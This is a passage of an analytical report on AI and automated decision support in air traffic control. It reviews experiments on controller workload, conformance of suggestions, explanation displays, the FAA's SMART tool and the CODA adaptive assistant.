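An FAA experiment gives some support to the pessimistic case. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) had 16 certified controllers work simulated traffic at two traffic levels, in both the radar and planning positions. The controllers had paper flight strips, electronic strips with a conflict indication, or full automation, which predicted conflicts and let them test a planned instruction before giving it. Each controller worked all 12 combinations of traffic level,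 position and equipment, and rated workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale.

The detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that more automation increased workload. Average workload ratings during the task rose with automation, but the increase was not statistically significant. Peak ratings were significantly higher with full automation than with the limited version, though neither differed significantly from paper strips. Afterwards, controllers said they had worked harder with full automation than with none. These results are good evidence that the tool failed to reduce workload and moderate evidence that it increased it.

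Part of the extra work fell on the team because, in heavy traffic, the planning controller was busy with the tool when the radar controller wanted immediate help. Controllers also trusted the software least in heavy traffic, although its algorithms had not changed. Willems and Heiney found that controllers used it less when busy, but their perceived workload still increased.

The controllers were new to the tool and had only several days of training and practice, so some of the extra effort might disappear with experience. The tool also left them to think of solutions themselves, so the experiment tested the effort of consulting software without the main benefit that suggestions offer. Where the expert observer noticed a difference in performance, it usually favoured the more automated conditions, so the controllers may have been controlling traffic slightly better while working harder.

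In *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation (OAIP)*, Zingale, Woroch and colleagues (2021) combined several newer tools in one simulated FAA workstation, including conflict prediction on the radar controller's own display, speed and route advisories for meeting arrival schedules, reroutes for airborne flights, data link, and electronic coordination between controllers. Sixteen working controllers, half with at least 15 years of experience and half with five or fewer, handled moderate and busy traffic, alone or with a partner.

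Controllers made some use of the tools, but complained of cluttered displays, confusing symbols and colours, and awkward commands. The more experienced group reported more difficulties. Having a partner increased overall use of the tools, which is discouraging for a short-staffed centre because controllers working alone need the help most but have the least capacity to operate the tools.

Zingale and colleagues compared traffic levels, staffing and experience, so their results do not show how hard the same controllers would have worked without the tools. The results do suggest that the break-even rule leaves out a drawback, which is that even a good suggestion takes space and attention from everything else on the display. Five useful tools may be harder to use together than any one of them alone.

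### Automated separation in a storm

NASA has tested a much more automated arrangement in simulated bad weather. For *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (2011), Prevot, Homola and colleagues had 12 controllers rotate through eight sectors in the central United States on four afternoons. Each three-hour run contained 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft. Storms grew or shrank during half of each run and covered up to 27% of the worst-affected sector.

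The software detected conflicts and sent most solutions straight to the cockpit by data link. It referred a solution to the controller for a decision only when it would cause a long delay or a large altitude change. Controllers concentrated on steering aircraft around the weather and delivering arrivals on schedule. They could request a route from the software and edit it before sending it.

Sectors that would normally hold no more than 18 aircraft held as many as 62, and workload seemed to depend on weather and arrival schedules, no longer on the number of aircraft. On a scale of 1 to 7, average mental workload was 3.67 without bad weather and 4.75 with it. Controllers called the calm periods "dull and boring" and the stormy ones "pretty intense". Workload stayed high for a while after the weather cleared.

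The automation removed the routine work, but the storm created the kind of work that controllers still had to do themselves. It is unknown whether the automation made the storm easier to handle, because Prevot and colleagues gave controllers the same tools in every run and had no unaided group for comparison. Controllers could not have handled that much traffic without the tools.

The simulation does show how weather can spoil a suggestion. The software assumed that storms would move in a straight line without changing size. A route that looked clear could therefore lead into a storm a few minutes later:

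| Storm and arrival traffic | Minutes in weather if nobody intervened | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, light | 329 | 45 |
| Shrinking, heavy | 233 | 51 |
| Growing, light | 502 | 144 |
| Growing, heavy | 664 | 325 |

Controllers and software avoided about four fifths or more of the exposure when storms were shrinking, but only half when storms were growing and arrivals were heavy. A tool that performs well as conditions improve can therefore perform badly as they worsen, when controllers need it most.

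Safety also fell well short of what real operations would require. The researchers scripted 1,450 losses of separation that would occur if no one acted, and 42 of them still happened. Late or missing conflict detection contributed to 64% of these, and controller error contributed to 12%. In 33 of the 42 cases, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which posed the same difficulty as BAW123's uncertain climb rate. Weather coverage did not seem to make such losses more likely.

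### What busy controllers do with their tools

Controllers may stop using suggestions when they become too busy. In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues compared two retired controllers, called Alpha and Zulu, who managed identical arrivals to Atlanta in separate simulations. The tools could propose a route that would bring an aircraft to a given point on schedule, and warned if a planned route created a conflict. Alpha usually built complete routes with them, while Zulu preferred to turn an aircraft off its route by voice and bring it back later.

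The researchers focused on the busiest of 17 runs. In that run, Alpha took an aircraft off its route five times, compared with about once in a normal run. Zulu did so 15 times, up from an average of 4.5. Both fell back on giving simple headings, which is quicker than building a full route.

The busy run was harder for Alpha, who relied more on the tools, than for Zulu. On a seven-point scale, Alpha rated the work 2.2 points harder than in the average run, and Zulu rated it 0.4 points harder. Arrivals handled by Alpha also flew further, though another controller's sector contributed to that distance.

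One run with two controllers isn't enough to show that the tools caused the difference, and Alpha seems to have made a special effort to help the researchers evaluate them. Both controllers had also spent their careers working without the tools and had only about a week to learn them. The finding that controllers went back to using headings is more convincing, because both did it and it matches what Willems and Heiney saw.

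Kraut and colleagues recommend quickly giving overloaded controllers just enough information to act by hand. In the Atlanta case, that might mean a single heading and the time to turn back instead of a route with several named points. They also recommend tools that adapt to how each controller prefers to work.

The newest trials provide little evidence on these questions because they test the suggestions more than the person using them. In January 2026, Kent and colleagues reported encouraging results from walkthroughs with British controllers and early simulator tests of Mallard. Its reasoning resembled the experts', and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Bluebird's researchers have also examined agents against standards used for human trainees, but an agent could pass and still produce suggestions that take too long to check. Applying the break-even rule requires timing controllers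 as they read, check and accept or reject an agent's suggestions, first in heavy traffic and then during a failure.

### Suggestions that match the controller

Two controllers can solve the same conflict safely in different ways, for example if one stops a climb and the other turns an aircraft. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a suggestion and the way the individual controller would solve the problem. A conforming suggestion should be quicker to check, because the controller is already considering a similar solution.

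In their best-known experiment, published in 2014, sixteen controllers first solved a set of simulated conflicts by hand, then worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Some of its suggestions were recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's different solution to the same conflict. The researchers disguised the repeated conflicts so that participants would not recognise them.

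Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. Conformance therefore raised the acceptance rate used in the break-even rule, and it probably shortened checking. If a suggestion for the 30-second problem in the first example takes 3 seconds to read and 12 to check, a tool with 75% acceptance would save an average of 7.5 seconds per conflict, while one with 50% acceptance would save no time.

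The controllers still rejected roughly a quarter of the suggestions that were secretly their own earlier solutions. Some may have solved the problem differently the second time, and others may have been wary of any suggestion from a machine. Either way, controllers would reject some suggestions even from a system that copied their past behaviour perfectly, so designers should not expect personalisation to remove the extra work that rejected suggestions cause.

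The European project MAHALO, which ran from 2020 to 2022, tried to produce conforming suggestions with machine learning instead of recordings. The researchers trained models on controllers' solutions and then tested suggestions with Italian and Swedish controllers. Some suggestions followed the individual controller's style, some followed the group's, and some aimed for the most efficient solution. The researchers also varied how much the display explained. Personalised suggestions had no consistent advantage, and controllers differed in what they responded well to.

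MAHALO's findings weaken the case for personalisation but don't refute the original experiment. A recording reproduces a controller's solution exactly, whereas a trained model only approximates it, and controllers may accept an approximation no more readily than another controller's solution. MAHALO also compared personal suggestions with efficient ones, which some controllers may reasonably have preferred.

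A deeper objection to conformance is that software cannot offer a better idea if it proposes only what the controller would have done anyway. That matters less during a failure than in normal operations, because an overloaded controller benefits from getting a familiar, safe answer a few seconds earlier. A more serious problem is that controllers' strategies change under pressure. In the busy Atlanta run, Alpha gave proportionally fewer speed instructions and more heading and altitude instructions. A model trained on Alpha's ordinary days would have suggested the wrong instructions when Alpha most needed help. To be useful in degraded operations, the model would need examples of how that controller works during failures. Most controllers experience too few real failures to provide enough examples, so simulator training is the obvious source.

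### The FAA's route-planning tool

SMART, the most prominent new source of AI suggestions in air traffic control, is a planning system that addresses a different problem. The FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to supply it in June 2026 and later extended it to all 22 American en route centres. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put the contract at $875 million over 12 years. According to the FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), the contract also covers a new data system for the national command centre, and SMART is an addition to that system.

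SMART compares expected traffic with what airports and airspace can handle. According to the FAA's fact sheet, it uses airline schedules and airport capacity as well as weather, traffic and staffing data. It predicts where too many flights will converge and recommends different routes or departure times, updating its forecasts during the day. The FAA and the airlines both see the results so that they can agree on changes. Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that the first version would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, and that officials hoped eventually to predict conditions up to six months ahead.

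The FAA began limited use of the tool around Washington on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff there can consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance. Accounts differ on who receives the recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that the command centre passes them to controllers, who may follow or ignore them. According to later reporting on the national rollout, local managers make that choice. The second account fits the tool better, since a radar controller cannot reschedule a flight that has not left the gate.

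Critics objected on the first day. Rep. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is near Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend the tool and said that controllers had been neither trained nor consulted, according to *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026). In a letter of 9 October, published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had heard that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They also questioned the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked for a pause.

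Other critics objected that the tool would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

The FAA replied that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review every recommendation. On 2 October, Beyer said that a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). In a mid-September speech, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*), but the national extension came about two months later.

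The FAA's reply is a good answer to the fear that software will direct aircraft into each other. The Washington collision happened a few hundred feet above the ground, on an approach to landing, and a tool that reschedules high-altitude traffic would probably not have affected it. The reply does not adequately address the complaint about training, because human review protects against bad recommendations only if the reviewers know when the tool tends to be wrong. Reviewing also adds work. Publishing the test results would address both concerns more directly.

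Planning routes ahead of time is also a different task from separating aircraft minute by minute:

| | Planning ahead (SMART) | Separating aircraft (Mallard, for example) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | Hours or days | Minutes, up to about an hour |
| Problem | Too many flights for a sector or airport | Two particular aircraft coming too close |
| Typical suggestion | Depart 20 minutes later, or take a route further south | Stop the climb at 32,000 feet |
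| Time to check it | Often minutes or more | Seconds |
| Result of a bad suggestion | Delay, or an overloaded sector | Possible loss of separation |

The longer horizon makes the break-even rule much easier to meet. A planner can spend five minutes checking a reroute without neglecting aircraft on the radio, and one good decision may spare several radar controllers a difficult hour. SMART could therefore reduce workload more during a well-forecast storm than any tool that suggests individual turns, provided managers use it to reduce traffic in the affected sectors and do not fill the space with other flights.

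It helps much less when radar or radio fails without warning because, like a ground stop, it can hold back later flights but cannot remove aircraft already in the air.

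## Displaying and explaining suggestions under time pressure

The time a controller needs to read and check a suggestion depends partly on the display. A controller can read "Stop BAW123 at 32,000 feet" in a moment when it appears beside the aircraft's symbol, but needs much longer when it is the fourth line of a list on another screen. Developers can attach an explanation, which may shorten the check or may only give a busy controller more to read.

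### Where a display adds work

If a suggestion for BAW123 appears on a second screen, the controller has to notice it, look away from the radar to read it, remember the callsign, and then find BAW123 among a dozen other aircraft. During that time, the controller is not watching the traffic. Putting the suggestion in BAW123's radar label removes the search, but the label has little room, and a longer one can cover another aircraft.

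Each extra colour, line or symbol also makes the others slower to find, a problem familiar from the FAA's cluttered combined workstation.

A display adds work if it makes the controller rely on memory. If a suggestion gives BAW123's new height but doesn't identify the aircraft BAW123 is avoiding, the controller has to work out which aircraft that is and remember both heights while comparing them. Later, the controller has to remember that BAW123 still needs to climb to 36,000 feet. A small mark in BAW123's label, shown until the controller clears it to climb to that height, would remove the need to remember the climb.

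Accepting a suggestion can take a controller five steps: opening a menu, choosing the suggestion, confirming it, speaking the instruction and typing the new altitude. Only speaking the instruction is unavoidable. Speech recognition software could match the spoken instruction to the suggestion, enter the altitude and clear the suggestion from the display. Rejecting a suggestion need not take any extra steps, because giving the aircraft a different instruction already shows that the controller has decided against it.

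### The FAA's rules

Zingale and Woroch (2019), in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, drew up rules for the FAA's developers from published research, their own studies and interviews with six users. They acknowledge that research on such tools in air traffic control is thin. Their main rules for displays are:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Make the recommended option stand out | The user finds it at once and does not confuse it with the others |
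| Show how reliable the suggestion is, and when it is likely to be worse | Users who run into unexplained errors may abandon the tool |
| Show the factors behind it, but only on request | The user can see what the tool has missed, such as a closed runway, without permanent clutter |
| Offer one suggestion when the tool is reliable and several when it is not | Users of a less reliable tool need alternatives to weigh |
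| Offer fewer suggestions when workload is high | Users have less time to compare them |
| Always show whether the tool is working, and in which mode | Users may otherwise wait for a suggestion that will never come |
| Use familiar terms and symbols | Unfamiliar ones cause mistakes and delay |

The rule about status matters most when a tool fails. According to research that Zingale and Woroch cite, people who do not notice a display change within 10 seconds are unlikely to notice it at all. A message that flashes briefly and disappears is therefore a poor way to announce that a tool has stopped working.

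Two of the rules are to show several suggestions when the tool is less reliable and fewer when workload is high. They conflict in degraded operations, when both conditions occur together. Both rules rest largely on one FAA experiment from 2017, in which people with no air traffic experience rerouted simulated flights. Participants did better with one recommendation when the tool was reliable and with three when it was not. They performed worst when workload was high and reliability was low. Under high workload, those who had learned when the tool tended to be wrong did better than those who had not.

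The experiment does not settle what to show a busy controller whose tool may be unreliable. A reasonable compromise is to show only the suggestion that depends least on the questionable data, or none if every option depends on it.

Zingale and Woroch also advise giving a recommendation only if it is at least 70% reliable. The threshold comes from studies in which imperfect alerts and advice still helped people. In one, suggestions that resolved conflicts 80% of the time led to better performance than no suggestions. But whether 70% is enough depends on how long the controller takes to read and check each suggestion. In the earlier made-up example, a conflict takes 30 seconds to solve unaided. If the controller accepts 70% of suggestions, the tool saves an average of 6 seconds per conflict when reading and checking take 15 seconds, but adds an average of 4 seconds when they take 25.

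Showing a reliability figure can change how people use a tool. Zingale and Woroch describe an experiment by Douglas Wiegmann in which people worked with an aid that was right 80% of the time, but did not know that figure. Some agreed with it about 95% of the time. Others agreed about 82% of the time, apparently trying to match the accuracy they had seen, and did worse. If people cannot tell which answers are wrong, and the only choice is to agree or disagree, the expected scores are:

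agreeing 95% of the time: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% correct

agreeing 82% of the time: 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 69% correct

Controllers are in a better position because they can check each suggestion against the traffic. Knowing which suggestions need closer checking helps them more than an overall percentage does. One FAA tool for managing departures around storms comes close to providing this. It lets traffic managers display how accurate recent weather forecasts were at 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead, and some use those scores to decide how much to trust the current forecast. With a similar score, controllers in NASA's storm simulation might have noticed that the suggested routes were getting worse as the storms grew.

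The FAA's general design standard, which the handbook reprints in part, advises against decision aids when the solution is obvious or there is too little time to act on it.

### The Toulouse experiment

France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse hosted a direct test of explanations for conflict suggestions. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centres. Software generated solutions to conflicts in a fictitious sector, and each participant saw them in three forms:

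- **Solution only**, which the researchers call the "black box". It drew the new flight paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- **Heat map**. It added green areas where an aircraft could safely turn and red areas where it would meet another.
- **Storyboard**. It showed the solution as a series of pictures, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after a delay.

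For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds, then drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions. Each form came with one practice conflict and two that counted toward the results.

Participants found the plain solution easier to understand than the storyboard, and more acceptable than either of the versions with explanations, the heat map and the storyboard. Experts rated it significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.021) and the storyboard (p = 0.002), where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the displays were equally acceptable. Students' ratings showed no significant preference. In the discussions afterwards, all 11 experts and six students chose the plain solution, while three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly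 between the three displays.

An earlier paper, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, gives average ratings from nine experts, apparently the first to take part:

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
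| I understand why the software proposed it, easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the software proposed it, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The explanations made the solution harder to understand and did not clarify the reasons for it. Confidence and situation awareness were slightly higher with the explanations, but there were only nine participants, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

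The experts' comments help explain the ratings. They said the heat map cluttered the radar picture and could hide other aircraft. They also objected to its red areas, because red on their displays means they must act immediately. One said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Most participants saw little use for suggestions in conflicts between two aircraft, but thought the plain version might help with three or more. Some, more often students, said that seeing a different solution made them doubt their own.

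The experiment did not reproduce the time pressure that worried the experts. Participants had to look at every solution for at least 30 seconds, which is as long as it takes to solve the whole conflict in the earlier hypothetical example. They had no other traffic to handle and little practice with the new displays. Some participants might have changed their opinions if the heat map had been better or if they had used it for a month.

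### Brain recordings

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared only the plain solution and the heat map. Their 21 participants match those in the 2024 paper in age, sex and job, so they were probably the same people. The researchers measured workload with the usual EEG index.

The index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), by a similar amount for experts and students. Most of the variation in the readings came from differences between people. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation but about a fifth of the variation within individuals, so the effect was not trivial.

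Cartocci and colleagues conclude that visual explanations reduce mental effort. They may be right, because a green area shows at a glance what the controller would otherwise have to imagine. But a lower index could also mean that participants thought less hard about whether the solution was right. The researchers did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, which might have helped show which interpretation is correct. The comparison also used only one conflict per display, after a practice run.

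Expertise affected participants' opinions more than it affected their brain activity. Students were significantly more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to help their work more, whichever display they saw. Students often lack the ready solution that an instructor with 15 years' experience can compare with the software's.

The two papers contradict each other on whether participants wanted the explanation. Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). The 2024 paper used the same two questions and reports that participants found the plain solution more acceptable (p = 0.033). If the answers came from the same people, at least one result is probably wrong or depends on a difference in the analysis. The interviews fit the 2024 result much better, so the claim that heat maps make controllers more willing to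 use a tool deserves little weight.

### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, started from the controllers' needs instead of a finished display. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries online, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI had suggested turning one aircraft and changing another's height. They then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation, including these seven:

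| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts led to different suggestions | 6 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the suggestion | 4 |
| Doubting a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the suggestion | None, and 1 on request |

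Demand was strongest for paperwork, which controllers can do after the traffic has gone. Controllers also tended to rank reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant.

Controllers were evenly split on whether an explanation would help when they disagreed with a suggestion, which is when it could do most to prevent a mistake. One said an explanation could completely change a decision. Another saw no point in reading one after rejecting the suggestion. Most thought an explanation would not help if they already distrusted the system.

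For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would show a few words or highlight the relevant aircraft. They wanted fuller detail in replays afterwards. These are opinions about an imaginary tool, and the controllers may have asked for more or less help than they would use at work. Still, they also put detailed explanations mostly outside live control, even though they came from different countries and had not seen the French displays.

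### Catching errors or losing time

The best argument for explanations is that they can expose bad reasoning before it causes harm. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked British controllers to comment aloud as they watched two of Project Bluebird's agents handle simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision.

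In one case, an agent called Hawk suggested an instruction to protect a slower aircraft from a faster one behind it. The display highlighted the pair, and the controllers dismissed the danger because the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots and would need 25 minutes to close 5 nautical miles. Without the highlighting, they would have had to guess the reason for the unnecessary instruction.

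More information did not always help. The second agent, Falcon, also showed its complete plans for all the aircraft involved, which one comment described as "a lot to interpret". Seeing the agents' reasoning did not guarantee trust either, since the controllers often judged the agents' work below professional standards. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, or how many errors the controllers would have caught without the highlighting. The controllers also had no traffic of their own to manage, so they were free to study the agents.

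The main objection to explanations is that they take time to read. Suppose a suggestion saves 12 seconds, as in the easy-to-check case earlier, and its explanation takes 8 seconds to read. If the explanation appears every time and does not shorten the check, the tool saves only 4 seconds. If the controller opens it for one suggestion in four, reading adds an average of 2 seconds per suggestion, and the tool still saves 10. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which covers advice from systems that learn by trial and error, also calls for explanations that are both accurate and fast.

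Richer displays also have not reliably made controllers more receptive to suggestions. The MAHALO project compared a plain suggestion, a diagram of the possible solutions, and the diagram plus a table of reasons. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the type of display had no main effect on controllers' responses.

For controllers handling live traffic, the evidence favours showing a plain suggestion and highlighting the aircraft it concerns, with a short reason on request. The highlighting is the most useful part of an explanation for the space it takes, because it shows the controller where to check. Detailed explanations belong in training and review. For those settings, Kent and colleagues designed a tool that lets instructors and controllers replay each conflict and see which tactic Agent Mallard chose.

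Testing explanations on deliberately wrong suggestions could change this conclusion. None of the Toulouse, Bluebird or interview studies measured how many more bad suggestions controllers caught with an explanation than without one. If a two-second explanation doubled the number of bad suggestions caught during a failure, it would be worth showing every time.

### One suggestion before and after a radar failure

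BAW123 is climbing from 28,000 feet, and AEU666 is due to cross its path at 33,000 feet in just over five minutes. The software suggests stopping BAW123's climb at 32,000 feet. In the second case below, one of the centre's radars has failed, and the display has received no new position for AEU666 for 40 seconds. En route radar normally updates a position at least every 12 seconds.

| | Normal operations | After losing one radar |
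|---|---|---|
| Appears at once | "320" in BAW123's label; highlight on AEU666; "5 min" | The same, plus "Confirm AEU666 height" |
| Appears on request | Closest distance of 2.8 miles; the option of turning AEU666 behind BAW123 | Last reported position and height; the area where AEU666 could now be; the reason the turn is no longer on offer |
| Data age | No mark | "40 s" beside AEU666, counting up |
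| Uncertainty | Effect of a faster or slower climb, on request | Hollow symbol at AEU666's expected position; no figure for closest distance |
| To accept | Give BAW123 the instruction | Give BAW123 the instruction, then ask AEU666 for its height |

AEU666 flies more than 5 nautical miles in 40 seconds. If it turned by 20 degrees just after the last report, it is now nearly 2 miles from where the software expects it, and the gap is growing. Displaying a closest distance of "2.8 miles" would make the estimate look far more exact than it is. The software also withdraws the option of turning AEU666, because choosing a safe turn depends on knowing the aircraft's position.

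The suggestion to stop the climb depends mainly on height, so it can still be used after the failure. But if AEU666 started descending at 1,500 feet a minute just after its last report, it would already be at 32,000 feet, the level the software is suggesting for BAW123. AEU666 is unlikely to have descended without a clearance, and one radio call can rule it out. BAW123 needs about four minutes to reach 32,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, so the controller has time to give the instruction first and make that call afterwards.

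The Toulouse experts and the interviews by Fennedy and colleagues support showing a plain suggestion, with details on request. The Bluebird sessions provide some support for the highlight on AEU666. Keeping the warning about old data in view is based on the finding that people who miss a change in the first 10 seconds rarely notice it later.

The rest is design judgement, since none of these experiments tested a hollow symbol, a counter or a missing distance figure with controllers who had lost part of their radar data. A counter on one aircraft is easy to read, but eight ticking at once could distract the controller, so it might be better to show the number only when the age passes some limit.

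Whether to show "320" at all on a normal day is also a matter of judgement. Most of the Toulouse participants did not want help with two-aircraft conflicts, and an experienced controller would probably see this solution immediately, so highlighting the pair might be enough. The suggestion is more useful after the radar failure because it gives the controller a solution that does not depend on the missing position and shows the one fact that needs confirming.

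### When many systems report faults together

A single network fault can set off a burst of messages. Suppose one failed line carries a radar feed, two telephone connections and the link to the flight-plan computer. The control room's software might report each of the four losses, then outdated positions for five aircraft, then reduced service from conflict detection and speech recognition. The controller would receive 11 messages about one fault just when they are trying to check that all aircraft are separated.

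Other industries learned about this problem through accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Guidance for process plants now commonly treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood that one operator cannot handle properly. A controller also talking to pilots could probably handle fewer. The proposals below apply the same thinking to a control room. They are based on design judgement, not on trials with controllers.

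The display should order messages by how soon the controller must act and what happens otherwise:

1. Two aircraft are about to lose separation.
2. The controller has lost something needed to keep aircraft apart, such as radar or radio.
3. A tool that saves work, such as automatic label filling, has stopped.
4. A backup has failed but the main system still works. This message can go to the supervisor and technicians instead.

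Sorting the 11 messages by arrival time could put the radar message anywhere in the list, and sorting them by technical severity could put a message about a failed router above one about two converging aircraft.

Software can then combine messages that share a cause. The controller would hear one tone and see one line, "West radar lost, 5 positions old", while technicians would get the full list. Airliners already hold back minor warnings during take-off so that pilots can concentrate on flying. Zingale and Woroch give the example of a flashing red "No Data" message. This suits the loss of radar, but controllers would soon pay less attention to it if all 11 messages flashed red.

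Combining messages can hide a separate fault. If one aircraft's transponder fails in the same minute as the radar, the software may wrongly count it among the five. The display should therefore suppress the repeated messages but keep the mark on each aircraft. When the radar returns, four symbols go back to normal and the fifth stays hollow, so the controller can see that this aircraft has another problem.

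Conflict alerts need different treatment because they can fail without any visible sign. Controllers normally take the absence of an alert to mean the software has found no conflict, but after a failure it may mean the software has no data. The display has to show which aircraft the alert no longer covers.

Old data can also produce false alerts. Suppressing every alert based on old data would be risky because some will be real, so it is better to show these alerts with the time remaining before the predicted conflict and a mark indicating that the data is old. Zingale and Woroch cite an experiment in which pilots accepted false conflict alerts more readily when the alerts showed how soon the conflict would occur, because the pilots understood that predictions further ahead were more likely to change.

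When faults are intermittent, as in the American outage of 13 November 2026, the software should announce the first loss of a radar feed and then keep the feed marked as unreliable until it has worked steadily for, say, a minute. If the software instead announced every change, a feed that repeatedly dropped out for 20 seconds and returned for 20 would produce 30 loss and recovery messages in ten minutes. Controllers would sometimes treat good data as doubtful for a minute longer than necessary, but they would not have to decide every 20 seconds whether to trust the picture.

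## Assistance that adapts to traffic and the controller's state

Adaptive automation is software that changes how much it does according to the traffic, the tasks or the controller's state. Ideally it takes work from an overloaded controller and leaves a bored one with enough to do. But the controller then has to keep track of how much the software is doing.

CODA, the European project that tried to predict controllers' workload and fatigue, has published an unusually detailed design for such an assistant. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) explains what determines when the assistant helps and how much it may do. The assistant is a research prototype, and no authority has certified it for use.

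### What CODA can take over

CODA handles small routine tasks. It might point out that a flight needs a new transponder code, prepare a standard arrival route, or get a handover ready for the controller to confirm. "Taking over" a task means only that it moves to CODA's column on a screen, with a short reason and a way for the controller to take it back. CODA gains no authority to give pilots instructions that keep aircraft apart.

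A task qualifies only if it meets five conditions. It must not create or change a safety-critical clearance, and it must not immediately affect separation. Its duration and consequences must be limited. The controller must be able to see it, interrupt it and reverse it. Nothing in the traffic or communications may make it unclear who should do it.

The same task can therefore qualify for assistance at one moment and not the next. CODA may recommend a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but a speed change that keeps two aircraft apart is the controller's responsibility.

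Sweden, which has growing traffic and expects a staff shortage, is considering something similar. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang et al., 2025) proposes software that would carry out some tasks by itself while coordinating with the controller.

CODA has three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Decides who does each task |
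| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task | Approves or rejects each recommendation |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes a task and announces it | Can veto this within a short time, or take the task back until CODA starts on it |

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because controllers would struggle to remember what each of five or six did. A design with only two could not have separate modes for asking and acting.

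### From traffic levels to a mode

CODA uses three inputs. The first is traffic, including the number of aircraft and how they are converging. The second is task load, which covers routine tasks waiting or in progress. The third is the controller's mental state, which sensors estimate from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. Each input has a current and a predicted level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For mental state, a higher level means the controller needs more support.

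CODA combines the two levels of each input into a score:

score = (weight for now × current level) + (weight for soon × predicted level)

The two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode.

Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights, thresholds or waiting times, so all the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the current level has a weight of 0.6 and the predicted level a weight of 0.4. If traffic is at level 2 now and predicted to reach level 3, it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If task load and mental state are both at level 2 and predicted to stay there, each scores 2.0, and the overall score is 2.4.

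| Change of mode | Score needed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or more | 1 minute |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | 2.6 or more, with reliable mental-state data | 1 minute |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | 2.2 or less | 2 minutes |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | 1.6 or less | 2 minutes |

A score of 2.4 is enough for Proactive-Light but not for Proactive-Strong. After a minute, CODA starts recommending tasks it could take and waits for the controller to approve each one. The next few minutes might go like this, if CODA needs a confidence of at least 0.6 in its mental-state estimate:

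| Minute | Traffic now, soon | Score | Confidence | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Manual |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Proactive-Light |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | Proactive-Light |
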